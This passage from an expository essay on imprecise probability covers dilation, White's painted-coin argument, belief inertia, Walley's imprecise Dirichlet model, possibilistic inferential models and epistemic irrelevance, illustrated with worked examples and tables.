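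An example in the spirit of de Finetti shows how the principle can fail. Two people each receive a positive whole number, and an observer thinks no number more likely than any other. Each number then has probability zero, which is possible if probabilities need to add up only over finitely many events. Suppose also that learning one number doesn't change the observer's probabilities for the other. If the first person has 1,000, only a thousand numbers are no larger, so the second person's number is larger with probability 1. The same holds for any number the first person has, and the same reasoning applies with the two people swapped. The observer would therefore be sure that the second person's number is larger after seeing only the first, and sure that the first person's number is larger after seeing only the second, but cannot be sure of both beforehand.

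Unlike Williams's definition of coherence for conditional prices, Walley's requires conglomerability. The definitions agree when there are finitely many possible results. When there are infinitely many, Walley's definition excludes states of belief like the observer's, but it also makes models harder to construct. De Bock uses Williams's version to show that two separate models always have a least committal combination that treats their variables as epistemically independent. Miranda and Zaffalon found that such a combination may not exist under Walley's version.

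### Conditioning now and updating later

A person states the called-off price today. A coherent price today does not by itself determine what they should pay tomorrow, after learning $B$. De Bock, relying on arguments by Shafer, treats the two prices as equal when $B$ has positive probability, but points out that these arguments need a careful account of what it means to observe an event. Ann's case shows why. If she conditions only on the fact that Ben will be executed, her probability of living is exactly 1/2. But she has also learned that the guard chose to name Ben, so her probability has to take account of how the guard chooses.

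In the 1980s, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed a logical theory of how beliefs should change. Under one of its axioms, a person who learns something consistent with their old beliefs must keep those beliefs, add the new information and draw the consequences. In *Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-like Belief Change*, Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos (2025) ask whether conditioning satisfies such axioms when beliefs are sets of acceptable and desirable gambles. In their model, a person who learns that an event has happened becomes indifferent between gambles whose payoffs differ only when the event does not happen. If the event contradicts the old beliefs, their rule discards all the old preferences and keeps only the new information.

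Most of the axioms still hold, but the one about consistent information fails, as does a related axiom about learning two things in succession. The counterexample to the first has four outcomes and one accepted gamble, and a medical case has the same structure. A patient has received one of two drugs and will either recover or not. A doctor judges only that recovery is at least as likely as not, and then learns that the patient received the first drug. Adding this to the earlier judgement would give recovery a probability of at least 1/2, but conditioning allows any probability from 0 to 1, because the first drug may be useless and the second may account for all the expected recoveries.

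The medical case counts against the axiom more than against conditioning, because the doctor's judgement was about an unknown mixture of two treatments and shouldn't be applied to just one of them. Coussement and colleagues note that the event in their counterexample has lower probability zero, but the axiom would still fail if the doctor also gave the first drug a probability of at least 0.2. They prove that all the axioms hold in classical propositional logic and for precise probabilities, so the failure comes from imprecision. Adding a judgement can never widen a person's bounds, but learning that an event has happened is a different operation and can widen them.

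### Dilation

If the doctor learned that the patient received the second drug, the interval for recovery would also widen, from between 1/2 and 1 to between 0 and 1. An interval dilates when it widens whichever result a person learns. In 1967 Good published a proof that free information is worth having. Levi and Seidenfeld later reported an example of dilation to him, and he described the example in print in 1974.

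In some cases, the widening is easy to accept. In an example from Gong and Meng, two patients, Oreta and Tang, are about to receive different treatments, assigned at random. By symmetry, the probability that Oreta will improve more than Tang is 1/2. After the assignment, an observer who knows nothing about the treatments can say only that the probability lies between 0 and 1, because the 1/2 came from the random assignment, which has now been made.

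A more surprising case starts with a fair coin. Let $H$ be the proposition that it lands heads, and let $X$ be an unrelated proposition with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Every distribution in the credal set makes $H$ and $X$ independent. Let $Y$ be "$H$ if and only if $X$", which is true when $H$ and $X$ are both true or both false. If $X$ has probability $x$, then $Y$ has probability $x/2+(1-x)/2=1/2$, and

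$$P(H\mid Y)=\frac{x/2}{1/2}=x, \qquad P(H\mid \text{not-}Y)=\frac{(1-x)/2}{1/2}=1-x.$$

| $P(X)$ | $P(H)$ | $P(H\mid Y)$ | $P(H\mid \text{not-}Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Before the person learns about $Y$, the probability of heads is exactly 1/2. Afterwards it lies between 0.1 and 0.9, whether $Y$ is true or false.

The extra width comes from imprecision that was already there before the update. A bet on heads is the sum of a bet that pays 1 if $H$ and $Y$ are both true and a bet that pays 1 if $H$ is true and $Y$ is false. Each of these has an expectation anywhere from 0.05 to 0.45, but the two expectations always add up to 0.5, so the bets hedge each other. Learning whether $Y$ is true cancels one of the bets and so removes the hedge. Mahtani credits the philosopher Richard Bradley with a similar point, that the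 person's conditional probability for heads was imprecise all along.

### When dilation occurs

Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman made the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. Their conditions depend on how far an event $A$ and a result $B$ are from being independent, which Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, measure with the ratio

$$S_p(A,B)=\frac{p(A\cap B)}{p(A)\,p(B)}.$$

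The ratio is 1 if $A$ and $B$ are independent under $p$, more than 1 if they are positively correlated and less than 1 if they are negatively correlated. For $H$ and $Y$ it equals $2x$, so it ranges from 0.2 to 1.8 across the credal set.

Dilation is certain if, for every possible result $B$, at least one distribution that gives $A$ its lower probability makes $A$ and $B$ negatively correlated, and at least one that gives $A$ its upper probability makes them positively correlated. Conditioning on $B$ then lowers the probability of $A$ below its old lower limit under the first distribution and raises it above its old upper limit under the second. The coin meets this condition easily, because every distribution gives heads the same probability of 1/2.

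If a set of distributions is convex, the interval for $A$ can widen at both ends after result $B$ only if the set contains a distribution that makes $A$ and $B$ independent. Consider a distribution that gives $A$ its lowest probability after $B$. That probability is below the old lower limit, but the distribution's original probability for $A$ was at or above it, so $A$ and $B$ are negatively correlated under this distribution. Similarly, they are positively correlated under a distribution that gives $A$ its highest probability after $B$. A convex set contains every mixture of these two distributions, and at least one of those mixtures makes $A$ and $B$ independent.

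Dilation therefore requires a person to leave open whether $A$ and $B$ are correlated and in which direction. It cannot happen if every distribution makes them independent, or in the football example, where every distribution makes a win more likely given that the home team did not lose. Pedersen and Wheeler note that the earlier necessary conditions and sufficient conditions did not match, and they give a condition that is both.

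### White's painted coin

Roger White used dilation to argue against imprecise belief. In his example, someone who knows whether $X$ is true paints over both sides of a fair coin. They write whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side, and the false one on the tails side. A person who knows nothing about $X$ then sees the coin land with "X" facing up. The coin has landed heads if and only if $X$ is true, so this person has learned $Y$. If their credal set is vacuous about $X$, their probability for heads widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval between 0 and 1.

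White finds this absurd, because the writing seems to give a person who is ignorant about $X$ no evidence about how the coin landed. Joyce replies with a case where the person does know something about $X$. Suppose $X$ is the proposition that they have just won the lottery. They will be almost certain that "not X" is on the heads side, so if they see "X", they should be almost certain that the coin landed tails. The writing is evidence about the toss whenever the person has a precise probability for $X$ other than 1/2. On Joyce's account, a person with no view about $X$ has also received evidence, but doesn't know whether it favours heads or tails, or how strongly.

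Suppose the person later learns that $X$ is true. Combined with the writing, this makes them certain that the coin landed heads. Without the writing, they would have learned nothing about the toss from $X$. The writing is therefore not irrelevant, which supports Joyce.

Pedersen and Wheeler make a related criticism. They argue that the most striking examples of dilation, including White's, rest on an equivocation about whether the events are independent. $H$ is independent of $X$ under every distribution, but it is independent of $Y$ only under those that give $X$ probability 1/2. Someone therefore cannot hold all of the following:

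- the toss is fair and independent of $X$
- the probability of $X$ is imprecise
- the visible writing is irrelevant to the toss.

White could accept this and give up the imprecision. A Bayesian who assigns 1/2 to $X$ out of ignorance satisfies the other two conditions and avoids dilation. But this depends on the principle of indifference, so the objection is no stronger than the case for that principle. Pedersen and Wheeler also warn that concepts of independence that coincide for a single distribution are not equivalent for sets of distributions, and that dilation is possible when irrelevance holds in only one direction.

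Another option is to keep heads at 1/2 and let the probability of $X$ become 1/2 after the toss. Dempster's rule does something like this in an example that Gong and Meng take from the statistician Andrew Gelman. A boxer is about to fight a wrestler, and nobody knows anything about their chances. A witness then reports that a fair coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Dempster's rule leaves the coin at 1/2 and gives the boxer a probability of exactly 1/2. It would do the same if the witness had reported the opposite. This is contraction, and Gong and Meng consider it at least as troubling as dilation. If either report would rule out every value except 1/2, a person could have ruled out those values before hearing a report. White also rejects this option.

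Hart and Titelbaum, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, think the strangeness comes from learning an "if and only if" statement, which gives unintuitive results even with precise probabilities. If $X$ has probability 0.9, learning $Y$ raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9 and leaves $X$ at 0.9, though many people might expect the two probabilities to meet somewhere in between. This may explain why the painted coin seems so odd, but it does not explain dilation in general, since Ann, the doctor and the observer of the clinical trial do not learn such a statement.

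### Reflection

White's other argument uses van Fraassen's reflection principle, which requires a person's present probability for a proposition to equal their expected future probability for it. The person watching the coin knows that their probability for heads will become the same wide interval whichever side lands face up. White argues that, by reflection, they should adopt that interval now. But the coin is fair, so their present probability should be 1/2.

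The usual reply is that each distribution in the credal set obeys the principle. A distribution that gives $X$ probability $x$ expects its future probability for heads to average

$$\tfrac12\,x+\tfrac12\,(1-x)=\tfrac12.$$

The violation appears only if one treats the interval as the whole belief state. According to the encyclopedia, the credal sets after $Y$ and after not-$Y$ are different, because every distribution in the first gives $Y$ probability 1 and every distribution in the second gives it probability 0. The encyclopedia's lesson is that a set of distributions, rather than a list of intervals, represents an imprecise belief, and it cites work by Joyce, by Topey, and by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele for the same lesson.

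That difference is fairly trivial, since any two incompatible observations leave credal sets that differ in this way. A better reason to look beyond the intervals is that the distributions move in opposite directions after $Y$ and after not-$Y$. The one that gives heads 0.9 after $Y$ gives it 0.1 after not-$Y$. The person does not know now whether their probability for heads will rise or fall, whereas in a plain violation of reflection they would.

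The reply is still incomplete, because prices depend on the ends of the interval. With $X$ between 0.1 and 0.9, the person would now pay up to 0.5 for a bet on heads. They know that after seeing the coin, whatever it shows, they will not be committed to paying more than 0.1. This does not expose them to a sure loss, because they will not be committed to selling the bet for less than 0.9 either. But they can foresee turning down a bet at 0.4 that they would accept today, so dilation can be harmful even though it is consistent.

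Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, see a conflict between dilation and Good's theorem that free information is worth acquiring before a decision. Under some decision rules, a person would pay to avoid such information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bradley and Steele think Good's result partly holds for imprecise probabilities.

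### Can one avoid dilation?

Gong and Meng see dilation as a sign that the model lacks information the answer depends on, such as how the guard chooses a name. No updating rule can supply it. Dempster's rule and the geometric rule avoid dilation in the prisoners' case only through unstated assumptions that lead to a sure loss. It is better to add a judgement where one can be made. If Ann thinks the guard would name Ben with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, her probability of living lies between 2/7 and 3/8, much closer to the original 1/3. In White's example, the missing judgement is about $X$, and by assumption the person has none.

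Others prefer not to update on every piece of evidence. The philosopher Henry Kyburg's theory of evidential probability selects the most precise estimate available. This rules out dilation but, as Pedersen and Wheeler explain, conflicts with conditioning. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern propose a test of whether it is worth updating a given hypothesis on a given piece of evidence. Keeping the probability of heads at 1/2 after seeing the painted coin would be convenient for someone who had to bet on it immediately, but they would still need to remember the writing in case they later learned whether $X$ was true.

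Dilation is in many cases a short-run effect, and Bayesians often care more about the long run. Theorems by Savage and by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins show that people with different priors come to agree as they share more evidence, if their priors do not differ too much in what they rule out. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, report that Seidenfeld and his co-authors studied dilation partly because it contrasts with these results, and because the short run often matters more. But *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in certain models with sets of priors, dilation also appears in the limit as data accumulate, and works out the rate at which it does so.

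## Learning from data when almost nothing is known beforehand

Even without dilation, a credal set can stay wide because it started too wide. Someone who knows nothing about a hypothesis might let its prior probability take any value from 0 to 1. Almost no evidence can then narrow that range, a problem philosophers call belief inertia.

### Belief inertia

Suppose some evidence is $L$ times as likely if a hypothesis is true as it is if the hypothesis is false. Bayes's rule turns a prior probability $p$ into the posterior probability

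$$p' = \frac{Lp}{Lp + 1 - p}.$$

Updating leaves priors of 0 and 1 unchanged, and between them the posterior rises continuously with the prior. So if the prior ranges over the whole interval from 0 to 1, the posterior does too, however large $L$ is. Excluding 0 and 1 doesn't change this, because any posterior $r$ strictly between them comes from the prior $r/(r + L(1-r))$, which is also strictly between them.

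A narrower range of priors behaves differently. The table starts with priors from 0.1 to 0.9 and adds pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. The pieces are independent given whether the hypothesis is true, so their ratios multiply.

| Pieces of evidence | Combined ratio | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.993 |
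| 3 | 64 | 0.88 | 0.998 |

Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, describes an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly a tenth of them are. Each green marble drawn, with replacement, favours the first hypothesis by 10 to 1. Yet a person who starts with the full range of probabilities for that hypothesis still has the full range after four billion green draws. Only evidence that refutes a hypothesis outright can overcome this inertia. One red marble would do so, provided the person discards the distribution that made drawing it impossible.

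### Is the full range ever right?

Walley accepted inertia. He wrote that vacuous models "really are rather trivial" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and he thought this triviality appropriate for complete ignorance. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) defends a similar view. The vacuous credal set for a series of coin tosses includes distributions under which each head makes another head less likely. Someone who cannot rule these out has no reason to expect more heads after seeing several. Joyce likewise says that learning requires prior views about how data should change one's beliefs (quoted in Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*).

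This is convincing for complete ignorance, but Rinard's urn is different. The person knows exactly how likely a green marble is under each hypothesis, so they have views about how the draws should count.

Rinard concludes that the full range is never rational, and adds an argument that does not involve learning. If one urn has unknown contents and another holds a million marbles, all green except one, a person should be more confident of drawing green from the second. Every distribution in their set must then give green from the first urn a probability below 0.999999, which rules out the full range even without its endpoints. This makes little difference to betting, because someone with the full range would still swap a bet on the first urn for a bet on the second if they also received a millionth of the prize. The argument from inertia is more serious, because the full range leaves a person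 unable to use overwhelming evidence.

Her alternative is to treat an interval as an incomplete description. Saying that a person's probability lies between 0.00001 and 0.99999 then rules out the numbers outside that range but doesn't imply that the person is undecided among all the numbers inside it. These limits are enough for learning about the all-green hypothesis. Five green draws raise the lower limit to about 1/2, and ten raise it to 0.99999.

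### Stubborn priors

A coin of unknown bias is harder, because there are infinitely many possible chances of heads and a prior has to spread probability over all of them. A convenient family of priors, the beta distributions, has two parameters. The first, $t$, is the prior probability of heads on the next toss. The second, $s$, measures how strongly the prior resists data. After $n$ heads in $N$ tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

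$$\frac{n + st}{N + s} = \frac{N}{N+s}\cdot\frac{n}{N} + \frac{s}{N+s}\cdot t.$$

This is a weighted average of the observed frequency and the prior probability. The prior counts as much as $s$ earlier tosses, a fraction $t$ of which were heads.

Joyce mentions, but does not endorse, the idea of excluding priors that make heads almost certain or almost impossible. Vallinder proves that this would not prevent inertia. Suppose we allow only values of $t$ from 0.1 to 0.9, and then see 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. The prior with $t = 0.1$ and $s = 3{,}000$ gives heads on the next toss a probability of $800/4{,}000 = 0.2$. Larger values of $s$ bring this as close to 0.1 as we like. The probability each prior gives to heads would eventually approach the true chance, but after any number of tosses, some priors still give a probability that has hardly changed.

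The same limits worked for a single hypothesis because the likelihoods were fixed. Here, the data can also have little effect because a prior is stubborn. As Bradley explains, learning therefore requires a limit on $s$. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio between the beta distribution's usual parameters, $st$ and $s(1-t)$, but that ratio depends only on $t$, so limiting it does not exclude the stubborn priors, which have a large $s$.

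### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, which he developed in the 1990s, fixes $s$ and lets $t$ vary freely. It works as follows:

1. Each observation falls into one of $k$ categories. The categories have unknown chances $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$, which stay the same from one observation to the next.
2. A Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two categories, has a density proportional to $\prod_i \theta_i^{st_i - 1}$. The number $t_i$ is the prior probability of category $i$. These numbers are all positive and add up to 1.
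3. The set of priors contains every Dirichlet distribution with the chosen value of $s$.
4. If category $i$ comes up $n_i$ times in $N$ observations, Bayes's rule multiplies the density by $\prod_i \theta_i^{n_i}$. The result is another Dirichlet distribution, which gives category $i$ a probability of $(n_i + st_i)/(N+s)$ on the next observation.
5. Letting $t_i$ approach 0 and then 1 gives the bounds

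$$\underline{P}(i) = \frac{n_i}{N+s}, \qquad \overline{P}(i) = \frac{n_i + s}{N+s}.$$

With $s = 2$, the bounds for a success are:

| Data | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 6 successes in 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 600 successes in 1,000 | 0.599 | 0.601 |

The interval has width $s/(N+s)$, so $s$ is the number of observations that reduce the width from 1 to 1/2.

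Before any data, the model is vacuous about the next observation, but not about whether the first two observations will match. With two categories and $s = 2$, the prior probability that they will differ is $\tfrac{4}{3}t(1-t)$, which is never more than 1/3. Anyone who uses the model is therefore at least 2/3 sure that they will match, despite having no idea what either will be. Walley calls this combination near-ignorance. The assumption that results tend to resemble each other makes learning possible, and it is stronger for smaller values of $s$.

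The model is used, for instance, in classifiers and in the character recognition experiment in *Epistemic Irrelevance in Credal Nets* (de Cooman, Hermans and colleagues, 2010).

### Dividing up the outcomes

The principle of indifference gives different probabilities depending on how we divide the outcomes. In a puzzle from van Fraassen, a factory makes cubic boxes with sides of up to 2 metres. The probability that the next box will have sides of at most 1 metre is 1/2 if we divide the possible lengths into two equal ranges, but 1/4 if we divide the possible face areas, which go up to 4 square metres, into four equal ranges.

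Data reduce this disagreement but don't remove it. After $N$ observations, a uniform prior over the chances of $k$ categories gives a probability of $(n+1)/(N+k)$ that the next observation falls in a category seen $n$ times. If 6 of the first 10 boxes are small, the probability that the next is small is $7/12$, or about 0.58, with two categories and $7/14 = 0.5$ with four. The imprecise Dirichlet model with $s = 2$ gives 0.50 to 0.67 in both cases. Merging categories adds their values of $t$ but leaves $s$ unchanged, so the merged set of priors is the same set we would have chosen for the coarser categories. A uniform prior has $s = k$, so it responds more slowly to data when the categories are divided more finely.

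*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) describes two principles for representing ignorance. The symmetry principle requires an ignorant person to treat all categories alike. The embedding principle requires that the probability of an event not depend on how the other possibilities are divided. Walley proved that only vacuous beliefs about an observation satisfy both, so no single distribution can. A near-ignorant person satisfies both principles before seeing any data and can still learn from the data.

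### Choosing $s$

The two principles do not determine $s$. After 6 successes in 10, the interval is 0.55 to 0.64 with $s = 1$ and 0.30 to 0.80 with $s = 10$. A uniform prior over ten categories gives 0.35, which is below the interval for $s = 2$. A small $s$ can therefore exclude priors that many Bayesians would consider reasonable.

According to Bradley, Clinton Castro and Casey Hart argue that anyone who thinks the evidence requires one particular credal set should object to all such choices. To avoid being arbitrary, they argue, a credal set should contain every prior consistent with the evidence and with rationality, including the most stubborn ones. Bradley replies that a person may also have a view about how cautious to be. For example, someone who thinks 6 successes in 10 justify a lower probability of at least 0.5 must choose an $s$ of at most 2. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints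 on Imprecise Credences*, proposes constraints on the credal set as a whole. Bradley points out that a limit on $s$ is simpler, since we can check each prior separately.

Bradley's reply is reasonable, but it allows two people with the same evidence to differ because one is bolder. Vallinder argues that some concession of this kind is unavoidable. If a credal set had to include every distribution that the evidence left open, a person would have the full range for every proposition that their evidence neither entailed nor contradicted. A Bayesian with a single prior can avoid choosing a stubborn one, but this rule would require people to include them all. So the argument for credal sets has to be that they go less far beyond the evidence than a single distribution does, not that they never go beyond it. Vallinder also suggests giving each distribution a weight that changes with the evidence,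 so that a person can learn even when the range stays the same.

*Evidentialism inertia and imprecise probability* argues that Kyburg's evidential probability, which does not always update by conditioning, avoids inertia in a very broad range of cases while respecting the evidence.

The choice of $s$ matters less as data accumulate. After 600 successes in 1,000 trials, the interval is 0.599 to 0.600 with $s = 1$ and 0.594 to 0.604 with $s = 10$.

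### Imperfect observations

Piatti and colleagues raise a more damaging objection. Suppose we want to know what proportion of a population has a disease, but can observe only the results of an imperfect test. If the test can give both false positives and false negatives, a near-ignorant person learns nothing about whether the next patient is ill, however many results they see and however rare the errors are. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani had already reported this for the imprecise Dirichlet model in 2005, and the later paper extends it to every near-ignorant set of priors.

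The table shows why. It gives the probability that the next patient is ill after a single positive result, for different values of the prior probability $t$, with $s = 2$.

| $t$ | Perfect test | Test with 1% errors of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 0.0001 | 0.333 | 0.003 |
| 0.000001 | 0.333 | 0.00003 |

With a perfect test, one positive result proves that somebody is ill. Even priors that put almost all their weight on nobody being ill must then change, and the lower probability rises to 1/3. With an imperfect test, belief inertia returns because the result can be a false positive under those priors. More positive results would not help, because the set always contains priors extreme enough that all the results could be errors. The imprecise Dirichlet model normally avoids this inertia because each observation rules out a zero chance for its category.

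For us to learn in one direction, the test only has to avoid one kind of error. For example, if it never gave false positives, a positive result would raise the lower probability of illness above zero, even if the test missed some cases.

The result is troubling because almost every observation is subject to error. Zaffalon and Miranda (2009), in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, mention that someone collecting data may mix up "yes" and "no". A Bayesian with a uniform prior can usually ignore a tiny error rate because it barely affects the answer, but in the imprecise Dirichlet model, acknowledging the same error rate turns a narrow interval into a vacuous one.

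Piatti and colleagues suggest looking for weak priors that are still stronger than near-ignorance, and perhaps giving up the symmetry and embedding principles. For example, we could require every $t_i$ to be at least 0.01. The data would narrow the interval, but the answer would again depend on how we divide the categories, because merging three categories into one would give it a minimum of 0.03 rather than 0.01. With imperfect observations, we therefore have to give up either learning or the model's main advantage over a uniform prior.

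### When data contradict the prior

Near-ignorant people have no opinion about the next observation that the data could contradict. When someone does have such an opinion, fixing $s$ can hide a conflict between it and the data. Suppose an engineer expects between 80% and 90% of parts to pass a test, and gives this opinion the weight of 10 observations. The table compares fixing $s$ at 10 with letting it range from 2 to 10.

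| Parts that pass | $s = 10$ | $s$ from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| 0 of 10 | 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.13 to 0.45 |

With $s$ fixed, the interval is equally narrow whether the data confirm or contradict the engineer's opinion. Letting $s$ vary widens the interval only when the data and the opinion conflict, which seems right, because the engineer then has to decide how far to trust the earlier opinion.

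Near-ignorance still involves assuming that the order of observations is irrelevant. If 1,000 results alternate perfectly between success and failure, the imprecise Dirichlet model with $s = 2$ gives success a probability between 0.499 and 0.501 on the next trial, though most people who saw the pattern would confidently predict the next result. For a fixed $s$, the width of the interval depends only on the number of observations, so a narrow interval doesn't show whether the model is right.

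### Dropping priors that predicted badly

Another response to inertia is to change the updating rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal, inspired by Nic Wilson and Marco Cattaneo, to discard priors that gave the evidence an extremely small probability. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, this would remove the prior concentrated near 10% heads.

Vallinder describes a simple version with a fixed threshold. Suppose we draw two green marbles from Rinard's urn and discard every prior that gave this result a probability below 0.05. If a prior assigns probability $p$ to the all-green hypothesis, it assigns probability $p + (1-p)/100$ to drawing two green marbles, so only priors with $p$ of at least about 0.04 remain. Updating the remaining priors gives the all-green hypothesis a lower probability of 0.81.

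But if we apply the rule after each draw instead, we discard nothing, because every prior gives a single green marble a probability of at least 0.1. The updated range is still the full one, and the same happens after every later draw. So the result depends on whether we process the evidence all at once or in pieces. Vallinder adds that the order of the evidence can matter too, and that the rule may discard every prior. For instance, any particular sequence of ten tosses of a fair coin has a probability of only 1/1,024.

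We can avoid these problems by going back to the original priors each time and comparing each prior's probability for the total evidence with the highest probability that any prior in the set gave it. But the rule can still lead to a sure loss, because it departs from the generalised Bayes rule. For example, Ann is the prisoner who hears from the guard which of the other two will be executed. If we keep only the values of $\delta$ that gave the guard's answer at least 90% of the highest possible probability, her probability of living is at least 0.44 whichever name she hears. It was exactly 1/3 before, so she is open to a sure loss. The same happens to her with any cut-off above 75%, and a cut-off of 100% gives the same answer as Dempster's rule.

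A lower cut-off would protect Ann and, given enough data, could still remove the priors that respond most slowly to it, but we would have to choose the cut-off, just as we choose $s$. Vallinder's more basic objection is that discarding a prior the evidence has not refuted goes beyond the evidence. This is true, but every other way of avoiding inertia also goes beyond the evidence.

### Inferential models

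*Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) reviews a method that avoids priors. It starts with vacuous beliefs about an unknown quantity and produces lower and upper probabilities from the data. It does this by measuring how well each possible value of the quantity fits the data, rather than by conditioning the vacuous credal set, which would leave the set vacuous.

Let $R(z,\theta)$ be the probability of the data $z$ if the unknown quantity is $\theta$, divided by the highest probability that any value gives those data. The method assigns $\theta$ the degree of possibility

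$$\pi_z(\theta) = P_\theta\big(R(Z,\theta) \le R(z,\theta)\big),$$

where $Z$ stands for data we might have seen. This is the probability, supposing $\theta$ is correct, of getting data that fit $\theta$ no better than the actual data do. As with any possibility measure, the upper probability of a hypothesis is the highest degree among the values it includes. The lower probability follows by conjugacy.

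Suppose a trial has 6 successes in 10 attempts. A 0.6 chance of success fits this result best and has possibility 1. If the chance were 0.5, every result except exactly 5 successes would fit no better than the actual one. Those results would have a total probability of about 0.75, so a chance of 0.5 has possibility 0.75. No smaller chance has a higher possibility. The hypothesis that the chance is above 0.5 therefore has an upper probability of 1 and a lower probability of about 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. After 600 successes in 1,000 attempts, its lower probability is almost 1.

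Martin justifies the method with a guarantee about errors. If $\theta$ is the true value, the probability that $\pi_Z(\theta)$ is $\alpha$ or less is at most $\alpha$. Any false hypothesis leaves out the true value, so its lower probability is at most $1 - \pi_Z(\theta)$. The chance that some false hypothesis gets a lower probability of 0.95 or more is therefore at most 5%. This limit holds for any sample size, and even if someone chooses the hypothesis after seeing the data.

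No method that produces a single continuous distribution can offer this. The false confidence theorem, which Martin takes from work by Michael Balch and colleagues, shows that for every such method, there are false hypotheses to which it almost always gives high probability. For example, suppose the unknown quantity lies inside a tiny interval. A continuous distribution gives a small enough interval very little probability, so the false hypothesis that the quantity lies outside it looks almost certain. A Bayesian may reply that this hypothesis is only barely false. Martin answers that less contrived hypotheses have the same problem, and that the size of a hypothesis should not affect how reliably we can assess it.

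The method also works with imperfect tests. If all 10 patients test positive and the test has false-positive and false-negative rates of 1%, the hypothesis that nobody in the population is ill has an upper probability of $10^{-20}$. The imprecise Dirichlet model would still allow the next patient's probability of illness to be anything from 0 to 1.

The guarantee depends on the statistical model being correct, and it describes error rates over repeated samples. Martin argues that the method also has Bayesian-like properties for a single data set. But a low error rate does not by itself show that 0.25 is the right price for a bet on a particular hypothesis, given the 10 results we have.

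## Epistemic irrelevance and how it differs from independence

An engineer might think that knowing who supplied a part would not help her predict whether it will fail. With a single distribution, the standard way to express this judgment is to make the two variables independent. With a credal set, there are several ways to express it, and they lead to different conclusions. One is epistemic irrelevance, a notion due to Walley, which means that learning the value of one variable would not change a person's beliefs about the other. It does not require every distribution in the set to make the variables independent.

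### The definition

A variable $X$ is epistemically irrelevant to a variable $Y$ if

$$\underline{E}\big(g(Y)\mid X=x\big)=\underline{E}\big(g(Y)\big)$$

for every possible value $x$ and every gamble $g$ whose payoff depends only on $Y$. By conjugacy, the upper expectations also stay the same. If the credal sets are closed and convex, this means that the set of distributions for $Y$ is the same before and after learning $X$. When $Y$ has only two possible values, it is enough to compare the lower and upper probability of one of them. With more values, agreement about events is not enough, and we have to compare gambles too.

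The definition extends to judgements that depend on a third variable. $X$ is epistemically irrelevant to $Y$ given $Z$ if, for all possible values $x$ and $z$ and every gamble $g$ on $Y$,

$$\underline{E}\big(g(Y)\mid X=x, Z=z\big)=\underline{E}\big(g(Y)\mid Z=z\big).$$

*Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* uses the example of smoking, lung cancer and a medical test. Suppose a doctor thinks the test detects between 80% and 95% of lung cancers, and would keep those limits after learning whether the patient smokes. Given that the patient has lung cancer, smoking is then epistemically irrelevant to the test result. The doctor still leaves open that the test works differently for smokers and non-smokers, detecting 80% of cancers in one group and 95% in the other.

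A weaker definition would require only that beliefs about $Y$ be the same for every value of $X$, even if they differ from the original beliefs. For a single distribution the two definitions agree, because the original probability is an average of the conditional ones. Cozman and Walley (2005), in *Graphoid properties of epistemic irrelevance and independence*, point out that the two definitions differ for sets of distributions. In White's example of the painted coin, the probability of heads dilates to the same range whichever side faces up. The weaker definition would therefore count the writing on the coin as irrelevant to the toss, although seeing it changes the person's beliefs.

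Cozman and Walley distinguish epistemic irrelevance from causal irrelevance. A barometer has no effect on the weather, but its reading is relevant to a forecast.

### Irrelevance in one direction only

Suppose a fair coin toss selects one of two bent coins, A or B, and someone then tosses the selected coin. Coin A lands heads with probability $a$ and coin B with probability $b$. Both $a$ and $b$ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and they may differ. Let $X$ be the selected coin and $Y$ the result of its toss.

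Before a person learns which coin it is, the probability of heads is $(a+b)/2$, which ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. Afterwards it is $a$ or $b$, each of which has the same range. $X$ is therefore epistemically irrelevant to $Y$.

Now suppose the person sees the result but not which coin it was. The probability of coin A started at exactly 0.5. After heads it is

$$\frac{0.5\,a}{0.5\,a+0.5\,b}=\frac{a}{a+b},$$

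which ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. After tails it is $(1-a)/(2-a-b)$, which has the same range. $Y$ is therefore relevant to $X$, even though $X$ is irrelevant to $Y$. The table gives the extreme points of the credal set.

| $a$ | $b$ | Heads | Coin A, given heads | Coin A, given tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
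| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Heads is evidence for whichever coin is more likely to land heads, but the person doesn't know which one that is, so the probability of coin A dilates. The doctor is in the same position. If exactly 80% of her lung cancer patients smoke, a positive test result changes the probability that one of them smokes from 0.8 to somewhere between 0.77 and 0.83.

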